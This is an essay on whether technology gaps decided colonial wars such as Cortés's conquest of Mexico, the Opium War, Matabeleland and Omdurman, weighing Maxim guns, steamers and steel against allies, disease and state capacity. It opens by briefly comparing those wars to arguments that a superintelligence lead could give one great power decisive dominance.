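# Colonial conquest and the Maxim gun: did technology gaps decide these wars, and could an AI gap between great powers do the same?

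## The wars, the weapons and what it means to decide a war

Hilaire Belloc's *The Modern Traveller* (1898) contains an explanation for Europe's colonial conquests that many people have since accepted: "Whatever happens we have got / The Maxim Gun, and they have not." Hiram Maxim designed the gun, the first fully automatic machine gun, in 1884. It used its own recoil to reload and fired about 500 to 600 rounds a minute. But the conquests began long before it. Between 1519 and 1914, small European forces repeatedly beat much larger armies in the Americas, Asia and Africa, and historians still disagree about why.

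Some writers on artificial intelligence expect AGI, meaning AI that does most intellectual work as well as capable people, to lead to superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability. They now cite these wars because they expect the first state with superintelligence to hold a lead over its rivals comparable to the conquerors' lead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, likens such a state to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had already cited Cortés and Pizarro as leaders of small forces that took whole empires, in the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence* of *Situational Awareness* (2024).

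Belloc meant the couplet as a joke, which people who quote it tend to leave out. The speaker is Captain Blood, a crooked company promoter, and "they" are his own porters, who mutiny after he turns their promised wages into indentured labour. Blood mutters the couplet, his party shoots and hangs a few men, and the rest become "devoted". So even in the poem, the gun ends one mutiny but doesn't save the expedition. Every porter later deserts while Blood lies ill, and a local king kills him.

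### Seven wars

Seven wars supply most of the evidence.

- Mexico, 1519–21: Hernán Cortés's Spaniards and their indigenous allies fought the Mexica, the people of Tenochtitlan, who led the alliance that most books call the Aztec empire. The city fell, and Spain ruled Mexico for three centuries.
- Peru, from 1532: Francisco Pizarro's Spaniards and their allies fought the Inca empire. Spain won, though an Inca state held out in the mountains until 1572.
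- First Opium War, 1839–42: Britain fought Qing China. Britain won, took Hong Kong Island and opened five ports to its trade.
- Zululand, 1879: Britain fought the Zulu kingdom. Britain lost the first large battle and won the war.
- Matabeleland, 1893: Cecil Rhodes's British South Africa Company fought the Ndebele kingdom, in what is now Zimbabwe. The company won and took the country.
- Adwa, 1896: Italy fought Ethiopia under the emperor Menelik II. Ethiopia won and kept its independence.
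- Omdurman, 1898: A British and Egyptian army under Herbert Kitchener fought the Mahdist state in Sudan. The Mahdist state fell, and Sudan stayed under foreign rule until 1956.

Four of these wars were over before Maxim designed his gun, so "better weapons" meant different things in different centuries. In Mexico and Peru it meant steel, horses and a few slow-firing guns. By 1879 British infantry carried breech-loaders, rifles that load from the rear, and by 1898 they had magazine rifles, which hold several cartridges. Both fire far faster than a muzzle-loading musket.

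A technology gap in a war is a difference in the weapons, transport and tools that the two sides can use. Technology that a side has invented or bought counts only once it also has the ammunition, spare parts and people who know how to use it. Gaps close through diffusion, which means that rivals buy, copy, capture or steal the leader's technology, or invent it themselves. By 1914 the British, German and Russian armies all had machine guns based on Maxim's.

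None of the seven wars was between peer states, meaning rivals with comparable industry, science and armed forces, as the United States and China are today. Nor did any defender have anything like a second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear attack. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) treats this capability as central, holding that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's threat to retaliate. Applying the pattern of these wars to a contest between great powers therefore extends it well beyond the cases it came from, which may be legitimate but needs an argument.

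### Battle, war and lasting rule

The claim that weapons decided a colonial war is incomplete without a specific outcome. That outcome could be who wins a battle, who achieves their aims in the war, or who still governs a generation later.

In Zululand, winning a battle, winning the war and governing the country were separate outcomes. A Zulu army won the battle of Isandlwana in January 1879, overrunning a British camp. Britain won the war, burning the royal capital at Ulundi in July and capturing and exiling the king soon afterwards. It did not then govern the country, but split it among thirteen chiefs, some of whom were soon fighting one another. Britain annexed what remained only in 1887, and it was through this separate political decision that colonial officials came to be governing Zululand a generation after Isandlwana.

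Holding a country also seems to take different resources from conquering it. In *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion*, MacDonald (2013) argues that governments came to beat insurgents less often than in the nineteenth century because of politics, not because of their armies' structure or strategy. Nineteenth-century colonial powers had strong political will at home, little interference from other states, local collaborators and the freedom to choose their fights. Their twentieth-century successors faced apathetic publics and hostile superpowers, and were losing their collaborators. If MacDonald is right, a colonial army could keep every advantage in weapons and still lose the colony.

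The distinction matters for "decisive strategic advantage", a phrase that recurs in writing on AI. It is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead in technology and other strengths large enough to allow complete world domination. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes it as an advantage that the leader could maintain and consolidate indefinitely. Lopsided battles are weak evidence that a lead can secure such lasting rule.

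### What it means for a factor to decide a war

Suppose the outcome is fixed: the question is who won the war. "Decide" can still mean at least three things.

A factor may be necessary, meaning that the invader would not have won without it. *Causal models in epidemiology* gives the example of smallpox, which nobody gets without the virus. A factor may also be sufficient, meaning that victory follows whenever it is present, but hardly anything is sufficient alone. The *Educational note* on types of causes describes a 1976 model by the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman, in which causes are sufficient in combination. Several different combinations can produce the same disease, and the same is presumably true of conquest. One invader might win with guns and allies, another with guns and a civil war among the defenders. Finally, a factor may change only how many people die or how soon the invader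 wins, without changing who wins.

Credit for a victory is hard to divide among its causes. In an invented example, an invader with 300 men wants to take a walled town. Only a cannon can breach the wall, and only the town's neighbours, who hate it, can feed the army on the three-week march through empty country.

| | The neighbours feed the army | The neighbours refuse |
|---|---|---|
| The invader has a cannon | The town falls | The army starves on the road |
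| The invader has no cannon | The wall holds | The army starves on the road |

The invader needs both the cannon and the neighbours' food to take the town, and together they are enough. If the cannon's share of the victory is whatever the invader would lose without it, that share is 100 percent. By the same measure, the neighbours' share is also 100 percent, so the total is 200 percent. Splitting the credit equally brings the total back to 100 percent, but the split doesn't correspond to anything that happened, because the cannon could not have taken half the town by itself.

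*The causal pie model* (Wensink, Westendorp and Baudisch, 2014) gives Rothman's household example of a lamp that needs a bulb, a wire, a closed switch, a grid and a power source. There is no light if any one of the five is missing, so each counts as 100% of the cause and the system contains "500% causality".

The philosopher Robert Northcott (2008), in *Weighted Explanations in History*, turned the same idea into a formula that historians can use. The strength of a cause C is

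E(C₁ & W) − E(C₀ & W)

where E is the size of the effect, C₁ is the cause as it actually was, C₀ is whatever would have stood in its place, and W is everything else, held fixed. Score the fall of the town as 1 and its survival as 0. The cannon then has strength 1 − 0 = 1, and so do the neighbours. Northcott's own example is Waterloo. Assume, as he does, that neither the British nor the Prussians would have beaten Napoleon alone. Each then has a strength of 1, and this would remain true if the British had brought ten times as many men as the Prussians.

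The formula also applies to casualties. Suppose the 300 men would take the town with either breech-loading rifles or muskets, but storming the breach would leave 10 of them dead with rifles and 90 with muskets. The rifles' strength as a cause of the town's fall is then zero, but their strength as a cause of the casualty count is 80 lives. If the government at home would have called off any assault likely to kill more than 50 of its men, though, the rifles become necessary to take the town, as much because of politics as ballistics.

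It can still be meaningful to call one cause more important than another. Wensink and colleagues come close to denying this, since they hold that there is no "most causative cause" among factors that an outcome jointly needs. Northcott allows rankings where the outcome was a matter of probability. He illustrates this with made-up figures for the Nazi rise to power, giving it an 80 percent chance when mass unemployment, Hitler's charisma and widespread anti-Semitism are all present. Without the unemployment the chance drops to 10 percent, without the charisma to 20, and without the anti-Semitism to 30. The strength of each cause is the size of the drop, so the strengths are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and unemployment ranks first. They add up to 1.8, so they still cannot serve as shares of the outcome. This seems the right position for the colonial wars. The claim that the guns mattered more than the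 allies in a given campaign can be true or false, even though no percentage of the outcome can be assigned to the guns.

Even the ranking depends on what C₀ is. Kitchener's army at Omdurman had artillery, gunboats and magazine rifles as well as Maxims. Without the Maxims it would still have been very well armed, but with spears in place of every firearm it would have been a completely different army. Both comparisons are fair and may well give opposite answers, so people who disagree about whether "the weapons" decided the battle may be answering different questions.

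Nobody can rerun Omdurman, so we have to compare campaigns. Northcott advises looking for real situations that resemble the unobserved one as closely as possible. But which causes seem to matter in a comparison depends on what varies among the cases. Wensink and colleagues show this with phenylketonuria, a disease that requires both a mutated gene and a particular amino acid in the diet. All human diets contain the amino acid, so genes explain all the difference between people who have the disease and people who don't. If everyone carried the gene and only diets varied, diet would explain all of it, even though the disease would work the same way. Similarly, if every invader in a set of wars had local allies but only some had machine guns, the guns would seem to explain all the difference in outcomes. If every invader had guns and only some had allies, the guns would seem irrelevant.

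### The four explanations

The usual explanation is the technology gap: the invaders could kill faster, from further away or in greater safety than the people they attacked. A rival account holds that disease mattered most. Disease devastated the peoples of the Americas as the Europeans arrived, and malaria long kept Europeans out of the African interior. Other historians point to local allies, the people of the invaded region who fought for the invaders, supplied them or governed on their behalf. The last explanation is state capacity, a government's ability to raise money, produce or buy weapons, move and feed troops, and keep them disciplined.

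These overlap, state capacity and weapons most of all, since somebody had to pay for the guns and ship them. Northcott argues that a cause is not more important just because it came earlier, and criticizes A. H. M. Jones, the historian of Rome, for reasoning as if it were. Jones ranked barbarian invasions above internal decay as a cause of Rome's fall, partly because the invasions had helped to bring on the decay. If a campaign would have failed without the treasury's money, and would also have failed without the rifles that money bought, both were necessary, even though the money came first.

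## The case for industrial weapons: gunboats in China and machine guns in Africa

By one count, Europeans controlled 35 percent of the world's land in 1800 and 84.4 percent in 1914. Most historians explained this growth by what the conquerors wanted, such as markets, converts, glory or an edge over rival states. The American historian Daniel Headrick thought these historians took for granted how the conquerors were able to succeed. In *The Tools of Empire* (1981), he credited industrial technology, above all steam engines, better firearms and medicines such as quinine. In the introduction to *Power over Peoples* (2010), he calls technology "a necessary, if not sufficient, explanation" for the conquests of this period in Africa and Asia.

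The timing supports Headrick, because Europeans' motives for conquest changed much less during the nineteenth century than their means. They had wanted land and trade in Africa and Asia for centuries, but early in the century they were still struggling to get much of either. Britain lost a war in Afghanistan, France took Algeria only with very heavy losses, and one expedition after another failed in sub-Saharan Africa. Later in the century, conquest became, in Headrick's words, "cheap, easy, and rapid".

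By making conquest cheaper, better weapons could have increased the number of wars that Europeans chose to start, as well as their chances of winning each one. A government that would never send 20,000 men to conquer a distant kingdom might let a chartered company try it with 700. But European states also grew richer and better organized in the same decades, so we have to look at particular campaigns to separate the effect of the weapons from that of the state capacity behind them.

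Headrick finds technology "wanting" as an explanation for the British conquest of India, where he gives more credit to tactics and organization. His argument about industrial weapons applies to the nineteenth century, and so to five of the seven wars.

### The Nemesis and the First Opium War

When Britain went to war with China in 1839, its army still used a musket much like the one it had carried at Blenheim in 1704, according to *Imperialism and War Technology*, a summary of an article that Headrick published in 1979. The big change was in ships. European sailing ships had long dominated the open ocean, but they did much worse in shallow seas and rivers because they needed deep water and the right wind. A steamer with a shallow hull needed neither.

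The Nemesis was an iron paddle steamer that the East India Company sent to the war. The Saylor Foundation, a publisher of open course materials, describes it as the largest iron steamship in the world at the time. It drew only about six feet of water and carried two heavy guns on pivots. In January 1841, at Chuenpi on the river approach to Canton, it steamed into shallows that the larger British warships could not enter and helped destroy a squadron of Chinese war junks. One of its rockets blew up a junk with everyone on board.

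The steamers mattered most in 1842, when they towed the British sailing warships up the Yangtze. The fleet reached Zhenjiang, where the river crosses the Grand Canal, the main route for shipping grain to Beijing. British troops stormed the city and blocked the canal. The fleet then went on to Nanjing, where the Qing government signed a treaty in August.

Britain could still have blockaded ports and taken coastal towns without steamers, and it did some of this anyway. But the court in Beijing had already tolerated two years of coastal losses. Steamers let Britain threaten something inland that the court could not easily do without. *Imperialism and War Technology* calls the steamboat "a major factor" in the victory, which seems about right, since infantry still had to take Zhenjiang.

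Britain's aims were also limited. It wanted open ports, better terms of trade, compensation and an island to trade from, and it did not try to govern China. To win, it only had to make further resistance worse for the Qing than granting these concessions. A few steamers and some thousands of troops could do that, but they could not have conquered an empire of several hundred million people, let alone ruled it. The Opium War is therefore good evidence that a technology gap can decide a war with limited aims, but it provides very little evidence about wars of conquest.

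### From the musket to the Maxim

Small arms caught up over the next fifty years. *Imperialism and War Technology* divides the change into two stages. In the first, percussion caps made muskets fire more reliably, and then rifled barrels and pointed bullets made them accurate at longer range. The second ran from the breech-loader to the Maxim.

| Weapon | Rounds a minute (approximate) | How it reloads |
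|---|---|---|
| Muzzle-loading musket | 2–3 | The soldier rams powder and ball down the barrel |
| Single-shot breech-loader, such as the Martini-Henry | 10 | The soldier works a lever and inserts one cartridge |
| Magazine rifle, such as the Lee-Metford | 12 or more | The soldier works a bolt, and a spring lifts the next cartridge |
| Maxim gun | 500–600 | The recoil reloads the gun |

*Battle of Omdurman* (Cartwright, 2026) gives the figure of 12 for British riflemen in that battle. A man with a magazine rifle could fire faster than this, but he would soon empty the magazine. A soldier could also reload a breech-loader lying down, an advantage that a table of rates doesn't show.

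Gunners had to crank earlier machine guns by hand, and the guns often jammed. Maxim used the recoil from each shot to load the next one. When the gun fires, a jointed arm, straight like a locked knee, is holding a metal block against the rear of the barrel. The recoil pushes the barrel and block backward together for a short distance. Then the joint bends and frees the block, which keeps moving back, pulling the empty case out of the barrel and a new cartridge out of the belt. The recoil has also stretched a spring, which now pulls the parts forward as the new cartridge goes into the barrel. If the gunner is still pressing the trigger, the gun fires again. The whole cycle takes about a tenth of a second.

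The canvas belt held 250 cartridges, enough for about half a minute of continuous fire. A bare barrel would soon have overheated at that rate, so Maxim surrounded it with a water jacket. The water absorbed the heat until it boiled away, and then the crew had to find more. The gun weighed about 27 kilograms without its mount, and four to six men usually operated it.

A Maxim firing 600 rounds a minute matched the fire of 50 riflemen shooting 12 rounds a minute each. No crew could keep up that rate for long, so the comparison overstates the gun's firepower, but it helps in judging how much a few Maxims added to a particular army.

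### Matabeleland, 1893

The Maxim probably mattered most in small columns, and the British South Africa Company's invasion of Matabeleland is the best example. Major Patrick Forbes led about 700 Company men and an unknown number of African auxiliaries towards Bulawayo, the capital of the Ndebele king Lobengula. They had five Maxims, three other rapid-firing guns and two cannon. By the rough measure above, the five Maxims were worth 250 extra riflemen, more than a third of the column, whom the Company did not have to recruit, feed or pay.

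An estimated 3,500 to 6,000 Ndebele attacked the column's camp near the Shangani River at about two in the morning on 25 October. The sentries raised the alarm in time, and the Company's men fired from inside a ring of wagons. About 1,500 Ndebele and four of Forbes's men died.

A week later, on 1 November, some 2,000 Ndebele with rifles and 4,000 other warriors attacked the column at Bembezi, this time in daylight. They charged three times and lost about 2,500 dead. Lobengula burned his capital and fled, and the Company occupied the ruins on 4 November. The death tolls are round numbers and presumably the victors' guesses, but Shangani would look like an even fight only if they were wrong by a factor of a hundred.

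In December, a smaller force had to fight the Ndebele without any Maxims. Forbes was pursuing Lobengula north, and on the 3rd he sent Major Allan Wilson across the Shangani to scout. Wilson found the king's trail, stayed on the far bank overnight and asked for more men and a Maxim. Forbes sent 21 men but no Maxim. The next morning about 3,000 Ndebele, perhaps half of them with Martini-Henry rifles, surrounded Wilson's 37 men in the bush. Three of the patrol rode off to get help. The river had flooded, no help came, and the Ndebele killed the other 34.

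The contrast with October is weak evidence of what the Maxims were worth, because too many other things had changed. The Ndebele outnumbered the Company's men by between five and nine to one at the first Shangani battle, but they outnumbered Wilson's men by about eighty to one, and Wilson had no wagons to fight behind. Maxims also did not guarantee success that day. Forbes had his Maxims on the south bank when about 300 hidden Ndebele riflemen caught his column in the open. They aimed at the guns and horses and drove his men back to cover.

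Even so, Wilson's men are said to have killed more than 400 of their attackers with rifles and revolvers, over ten each. If this is even half true, a Company force without Maxims was still extremely dangerous. Most likely, breech-loading rifles gave the Company a large advantage over an army that charged, and the Maxims let it use this advantage with far fewer men. The patrol's destruction did not save the kingdom. Lobengula died in January 1894 and his chiefs submitted soon afterwards, though the Ndebele rose against the Company in 1896.

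### Omdurman, 2 September 1898

Omdurman was a much larger battle, and it had a much better witness in Winston Churchill, who fought there as a young cavalry officer. In *The River War*, he lists Kitchener's army unit by unit. It had 8,200 British and 17,600 Egyptian soldiers, though many of the "Egyptians" were Sudanese. On land they had 44 artillery guns and 20 Maxims. Ten gunboats on the Nile carried another 36 guns and 24 Maxims. Some of the gunboats had come up in pieces on Kitchener's railway.

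That makes 44 Maxims in total, though other writers give quite different numbers. This may be partly because the army also had Maxim-Nordenfeldts, which were light artillery and should not be counted. Four of the 44 may have missed the battle because the gunboat carrying them, the Zafir, sank on 29 August, according to the military history website British Battles. Unless the crew saved those guns, 40 is the safer figure for the day of the battle.

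The Mahdists followed the Khalifa, Abdullah, who had succeeded the religious leader known as the Mahdi. Churchill puts their army at about 50,000, and EBSCO's *Battle of Omdurman* gives 35,000 to 52,000. Most carried swords and spears, but thousands had older rifles or muskets.

Kitchener's officers worried more about the night before the battle than about the battle itself. Churchill writes that in the dark they could not have opened fire until the enemy was within 400 yards, and a mass of swordsmen might have broken through a line only two men deep. But the Khalifa waited for daylight. Churchill considers his plan clever except for one "extraordinary miscalculation of the power of modern weapons".

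The Mahdists began to advance at about 5:50 a.m. About 14,000 of them came straight across open ground at Kitchener's line, which formed a long curve with its back to the river. The artillery opened fire at about 3,000 yards. The journalist G. W. Steevens, quoted by Cartwright, saw British infantry firing volleys at 2,000 yards. Churchill doesn't say at what range the Maxims opened fire, but in his account they join in with the infantry after the shelling has started. They fired rifle cartridges, so their range would have been similar to the rifles'. Some of the Maxims boiled off all their cooling water, and their crews refilled them from the Cameron Highlanders' water bottles.

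None of the attackers reached Kitchener's line. They were stopped about 800 yards from the British, who had magazine rifles, but got to within 300 yards of the Sudanese battalions, who had single-shot Martini-Henrys. By eight o'clock the attack was over, with more than 2,000 Mahdists dead and perhaps as many wounded. Kitchener's line had lost a little over 150 men killed and wounded.

Meanwhile almost 15,000 more Mahdists had attacked the Egyptian cavalry and the Camel Corps in the Kerreri Hills to the north. They could run faster than the camels on the rocky ground. They came within about 400 yards of the Camel Corps and nearly cut it off from the river. A gunboat arrived and stopped them at short range with Maxims, quick-firing guns and rifles. The cavalry then drew this part of the Khalifa's army three miles away from the main battle.

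Kitchener now wanted to reach the city before the Mahdists could go back and defend it street by street. The 21st Lancers, fewer than 400 men, rode ahead to clear the way and charged what looked like a thin line of riflemen. About 2,700 men were behind it in a dry watercourse. The two sides fought hand to hand for two minutes, mostly with lances, swords and spears, and the regiment had 70 men killed or wounded and lost 119 horses. Then the Lancers dismounted and opened fire with their carbines, and the Mahdists withdrew.

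That charge is the closest thing in the battle to a test of what would have happened without the firepower. The Lancers made up about one in 65 of Kitchener's men but about one in seven of his casualties. Churchill wrote that the rest of the battle "might have been a massacre; but here the fight was fair".

The most dangerous moment came after nine o'clock, when the army was marching towards the city and a gap had opened in front of its rear brigade. Colonel Hector MacDonald commanded this brigade, which had three Sudanese battalions, one Egyptian battalion, three artillery batteries and eight Maxims. The Khalifa's reserve of 15,000 men came out from behind a hill and attacked it from the south-west. Other brigades turned back and hit the attackers in the flank. As the reserve's assault was failing, the men who had chased the cavalry came down from the Kerreri Hills and attacked MacDonald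 from the north-west.

MacDonald moved his battalions and guns one at a time from the first front to the second. His Sudanese soldiers were firing as fast as they could load, mostly without aiming, and their officers could not stop them. By Churchill's account, the soldiers were down to "scarcely three rounds per man", with the nearest attackers about 100 yards away, when the Lincolnshire Regiment arrived on their flank. The Lincolns fired about 60 rounds each and drove the attack back. British Battles notes that other accounts say the Lincolns arrived after MacDonald's own men had won.

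The two attacks on MacDonald's brigade were supposed to happen at the same time. Churchill thought that if they had, MacDonald's position would have been "almost hopeless", but that Kitchener's army would still have won the battle, with heavier losses. Both judgements are plausible. Bad timing and empty cartridge pouches put MacDonald's brigade in real danger, but five other brigades and most of the artillery were within reach.

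By half past eleven the Mahdist army was fleeing. Churchill puts its dead at more than 9,000, British Battles at 9,700 and Cartwright at 11,000 or more. Kitchener's side had 482 killed and wounded according to British Battles, and fewer than fifty dead according to the introduction to *Winston Churchill's account of the Battle of Omdurman*, an Oxford University Press teaching document. Cartwright's total of 291 casualties for Kitchener's side must be too low, because Churchill's figures for separate parts of the day already add up to about 400.

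Five months earlier, in April 1898, Kitchener had used the same army to attack a Mahdist force of at most 12,000 men who stayed behind a thorn fence and trenches at the Atbara river. He won, and the official estimate was that 3,000 Mahdists died. But 559 of his own men were killed or wounded, more than at Omdurman, where he faced an army over four times as large. About 400 of them fell in the five minutes it took to get through the fence and trenches.

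The difference was mainly in who attacked. *Imperialism and War Technology* argues the same of colonial wars in general: the new weapons favoured the defender, and the invaded armies suffered because they usually charged. This qualifies the case for the weapons. They gave Kitchener an enormous advantage in one kind of battle, and the Khalifa chose to fight that kind. He could instead have defended the Shabluka gorge, downstream of the city, where Kitchener's boats had to pass in single file through a channel 200 yards wide. Churchill thought a few hundred riflemen and some field guns could have closed the gorge. The Mahdists had built five forts there but left them empty.

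### How much of the killing the Maxims did

Churchill does not divide the dead at Omdurman by weapon, so the Maxims' share has to be inferred from indirect evidence, most of which suggests that they did less than their fame implies. If each Maxim again counts as 50 riflemen, all 44 were equivalent to 2,200 men, in an army of 25,800 that also had 80 pieces of artillery. That is less than a tenth of the army, compared with more than a third of the column in Matabeleland by the same calculation.

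The artillery also fired first. About twenty shells hit one Mahdist division in the first minute after it came over a ridge 2,800 yards away, and it broke up into thin lines before the infantry had fired at it. The difference between 800 yards and 300 yards in the first attack suggests that the rifles mattered a great deal, since both parts of the line had support from Maxims and artillery. This isn't a clean comparison, because the British battalions had different training and gunboats close by. Their commander also had the tips of their small Lee-Metford bullets filed down to cause worse wounds, because experience in India had suggested that the bullets often failed to stop a charging man.

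Some of the evidence is more favourable to the Maxims. HistoryNet credits them with mowing down the leading ranks of the first attack, and Steevens wrote of lines of men stopping dead in front of "shrapnel shell or a Maxim". Churchill ranks the weapons only in his account of the second attack on MacDonald, where he writes that the Mahdists suffered "fearfully" from the batteries and the eight Maxims, and less from the wild rifle fire of MacDonald's Sudanese troops. A mounted machine gun stays aimed where its crew pointed it, even when the troops around it are panicking.

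Without the Maxims alone, Kitchener would very probably still have won, although MacDonald's brigade might not have survived. Without any modern firearms or artillery, he would have had 25,800 men with bayonets and lances against perhaps twice as many with swords and spears, some of whom also had rifles. The Lancers' two minutes in the watercourse suggest that such a fight would have gone badly for him. If Kitchener could have won without his Maxims, that would undercut a literal reading of Belloc's couplet but not Headrick's argument, which is about the whole revolution in firearms.

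### The guns that African armies already had

Many of the defeated armies had guns too, and if guns decided these wars, it seems odd that owning them helped so little. The Zulu had about 8,000 firearms when Britain invaded in 1879. About half of the Merina army that fought the French in Madagascar in 1895 had rifles. Rhodes's agents had given Lobengula 1,000 Martini-Henrys as part payment for a mining concession, and his 2,000 riflemen at Bembezi outnumbered the whole Company column. The Mahdists had captured rifles, artillery and even a few machine guns from the Egyptian armies they beat in the 1880s.

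Defenders of the technological explanation reply that most of these guns were old, short of ammunition or in the hands of men who had not learned to shoot. There is good evidence for each point. Many of the Zulu guns were muskets of a kind that European armies had discarded. The mining concession gave Lobengula 100,000 cartridges for his 1,000 rifles, or 100 per rifle. That left very little for target practice, given that the Lincolns fired 60 rounds per man in a few minutes at Omdurman. A Company trooper at Shangani said the Ndebele shot so inaccurately that they did hardly any damage, and in December most of the first volley at Wilson's patrol went over the men's heads. EBSCO describes the Mahdists' rifles at Omdurman as dilapidated single-shot weapons. The first shells from the Mahdists' artillery landed about fifty yards short of Kitchener's fence.

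This answers the objection, since only usable weapons count towards a technology gap, and 2,000 Ndebele riflemen with little practice were far behind 700 Company men with plenty. It also explains why the Ndebele did much better in December, when Wilson's patrol could not get away and the Ndebele fired from cover in thick bush, at close range, where poor shooting mattered less.

But if a rifle counts only when its owner has training and a steady supply of cartridges, then much of the gap was in training and supply, which depend on money and organization. Headrick can accept this because he defines technology broadly, to include objects, "the skills needed to use them" and the systems around them. Under that definition, even military drill is part of the technology. This makes his thesis harder to refute, but also harder to distinguish from the claim that the better-organized state won.

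Kitchener's Sudanese battalions show how hard it is to separate the effect of better weapons from that of better organization. Many of their soldiers had once fought for the Mahdists. After the battle of the Atbara the army enlisted several hundred prisoners, and Churchill writes that many men who had served the Khalifa there "helped to destroy him at Omdurman". These men's courage and origins can't explain why they lost in April and won in September. In between they received better rifles, but also officers, regular ammunition and the support of Kitchener's artillery. Even then they nearly ran out of cartridges, because five months was not long enough to teach them to fire slowly.

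## The case for steel, horses and gunpowder in Mexico and Peru

Cortés and Pizarro had none of the industrial weapons that Headrick credits for the later conquests. Their few guns each took a minute or more to load, so the case for weapons in Mexico and Peru rests mostly on steel and horses. The military historian John Guilmartin made this case in "The Cutting Edge", an essay on the overthrow of the Inca empire in Andrien and Adorno's *Transatlantic encounters* (1991).

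Guilmartin did not think any one factor explained Spanish success in combat. His central claim was that the other Spanish advantages "took effect within a tactical matrix" that depended on swords, lances and other hand-held weapons (quoted by the historian Matthew Restall in a passage reprinted in Far Outliers' *Germs and Steel, Not Guns, Aided Early Conquistadors*, 2012). A horse, for instance, is much more dangerous when its rider has a steel-tipped lance, and a gunner can reload only if somebody keeps the enemy off him.

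### Steel, horses and guns in combat

Mexica warriors edged their weapons with obsidian, a volcanic glass that TheCollector's *Guns vs. Slingshots* describes as razor-sharp but fragile. Andean soldiers had slings, javelins, palm-wood clubs and maces with star-shaped metal heads, according to World History Encyclopedia. Restall argues that a steel sword was longer and less brittle than obsidian weapons, and longer and sharper than Andean clubs and axes. He rates the sword above a horse, a gun and a war dog combined. Both peoples wore thick cotton armour. It did not stop steel, but Cartwright (2022) notes in *Conquistador* that it stopped arrows well enough that many Spaniards adopted it.

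Spanish armour mattered too. Diamond (1997), in *The Conquest of the Incas*, writes that Andean clubs could batter and wound a Spaniard but rarely killed him, mainly because of his steel helmet. Unlike Kitchener's infantry at Omdurman, who could kill from 800 yards away, a swordsman has to stand within reach of the people he is fighting. Steel helped him kill them, but it also turned many otherwise fatal blows into wounds, so he could fight again the next day. One of Cortés's soldiers recalled that if all the wounded had stayed in camp during the siege of Tenochtitlan, no company could have sent out more than twenty men.

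Horses gave the Spaniards speed and height. A rider could charge into a crowd, lance people from above and get away before they surrounded him, and he could catch anyone who ran. Foot soldiers can stop cavalry on open ground if they stand close together with long pikes, but this takes practice, and nobody in the Americas had needed to learn it. *Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, a review in Times Higher Education, argues that Restall badly underrates the mounted lancer and compares the lancer to a T-34 tank.

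Guns helped the Spanish less than steel or horses did. A harquebus, the heavy handgun of the time, needed dry powder and a support for its barrel. Restall thinks a man who had one was lucky to fire a single shot before he had to use it as a club or draw his sword. Cannon were more useful, at least where the enemy had to attack in a crowd, but they were hard to move in countries without carts or draught animals.

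### Mexico, 1519–21

Cortés landed on the Gulf coast in April 1519 with about 400 soldiers, according to Lakeman (2025) in *Conquest of the Incas*, though other counts go above 500, not including about 100 sailors. He had 16 horses, 13 harquebuses and 14 cannon, some of them very small. He fought the people of Tlaxcala, who then became his most important allies. In November he entered Tenochtitlan as a guest, and about a week later he took its ruler, Moctezuma, hostage and tried to govern through him.

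This worked for about six months. In May 1520 Cortés went back to the coast to fight a rival Spanish force under Pánfilo de Narváez, which had come to arrest him. He won and recruited most of Narváez's men. While he was away, his deputy Pedro de Alvarado massacred Mexica nobles at a festival, and the city rose against the Spaniards. Cortés returned with far more men, horses and guns than he had first brought to the city, but he could not put down the rising or get enough food. The Mexica no longer obeyed Moctezuma, so he was useless as a hostage, and he died in the last days of June.

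On the night of 30 June the Spaniards tried to leave along one of the causeways that joined the island city to the shore. The Mexica had removed the bridges over its gaps. Canoes closed in on both sides, the column jammed at the gaps, and many men drowned. Cortés lost all his cannon. By modern estimates, he also lost 800 to 1,200 of his 1,000 to 2,000 Spaniards, along with perhaps 4,000 Tlaxcalans, though he admitted to only 150 Spanish dead.

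A week later a large Mexica army caught the survivors on the plain of Otumba. The survivors were a few hundred Spaniards, many of them wounded, and some Tlaxcalans, with just over twenty horses and no artillery. The horsemen charged into the Mexica ranks repeatedly, until Cortés and a few others reached the Mexica commander and killed him. His army then broke up. Cartwright mentions that officers in these armies wore prominent costumes, which made them easy to pick out.

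Cortés won at Otumba with fewer men, horses and guns than he had when he lost on the causeway. The most obvious difference is the ground, since horses could charge on the plain but not on a broken causeway at night. The enemy commander's death was partly luck, and nobody knows how large his army was. Still, the battle is good evidence for Guilmartin's emphasis on steel, because the Spaniards won it with almost no gunpowder.

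Cortés took the lakeside city of Texcoco at the end of the year and prepared a siege. By then smallpox had reached Tenochtitlan, and tens of thousands of local allies had joined him. At a muster in the spring of 1521 he had 84 horsemen, 650 men with swords or lances and 194 with crossbows or harquebuses. Other counts of his Spaniards range from 900 to 1,300. The allied towns made copper points for his crossbow bolts, and one of his soldiers thought them better than the Spanish ones.

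He also had thirteen brigantines, small warships with sails, oars and light cannon that his men had built for the lake. He put about 325 Spaniards aboard, more than a third of those at the muster, which suggests how important he thought the water was. He was right, because the first attack along a causeway, before the brigantines arrived, went badly. The horses were useless on the causeway, which was only eight paces wide, and Mexica in canoes attacked from both sides behind wooden boards that stopped most of the Spanish shot. Eight Spaniards died and fifty were wounded.

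When the brigantines came out, their crews waited for a breeze and then sailed straight into a mass of canoes, sinking many. Cortés then divided twelve of the brigantines among the causeways, where they kept canoes off the flanks of his columns. At night, two cruised the lake to intercept boats bringing food and water into the city. He had already cut the aqueduct, but that did little good until the brigantines stopped these boats.

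The Mexica adapted quickly. They drove stakes into the lake bed, with the tops just under the surface, so that the brigantines ran onto them and stuck. They hid thirty large canoes in the reeds, lured two brigantines towards them with what looked like supply boats, and captured one. On the causeways they attacked the horses with captured Spanish swords tied to long poles. Every night they reopened the gaps the Spaniards had filled during the day.

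The Mexica had their best day on 30 June 1521. They retreated in front of Cortés's division until it had crossed a deep gap without filling it, then attacked from all sides. They captured between 40 and 66 Spaniards and sacrificed them on a temple platform in view of the Spanish camp. Several warriors seized Cortés and tried to take him alive, but a soldier cut him free. Cartwright thinks this preference for captives often gave Spaniards a chance to rescue each other. It probably saved Cortés that day, though the Mexica had been willing to kill hundreds of Spaniards during the flight of 1520.

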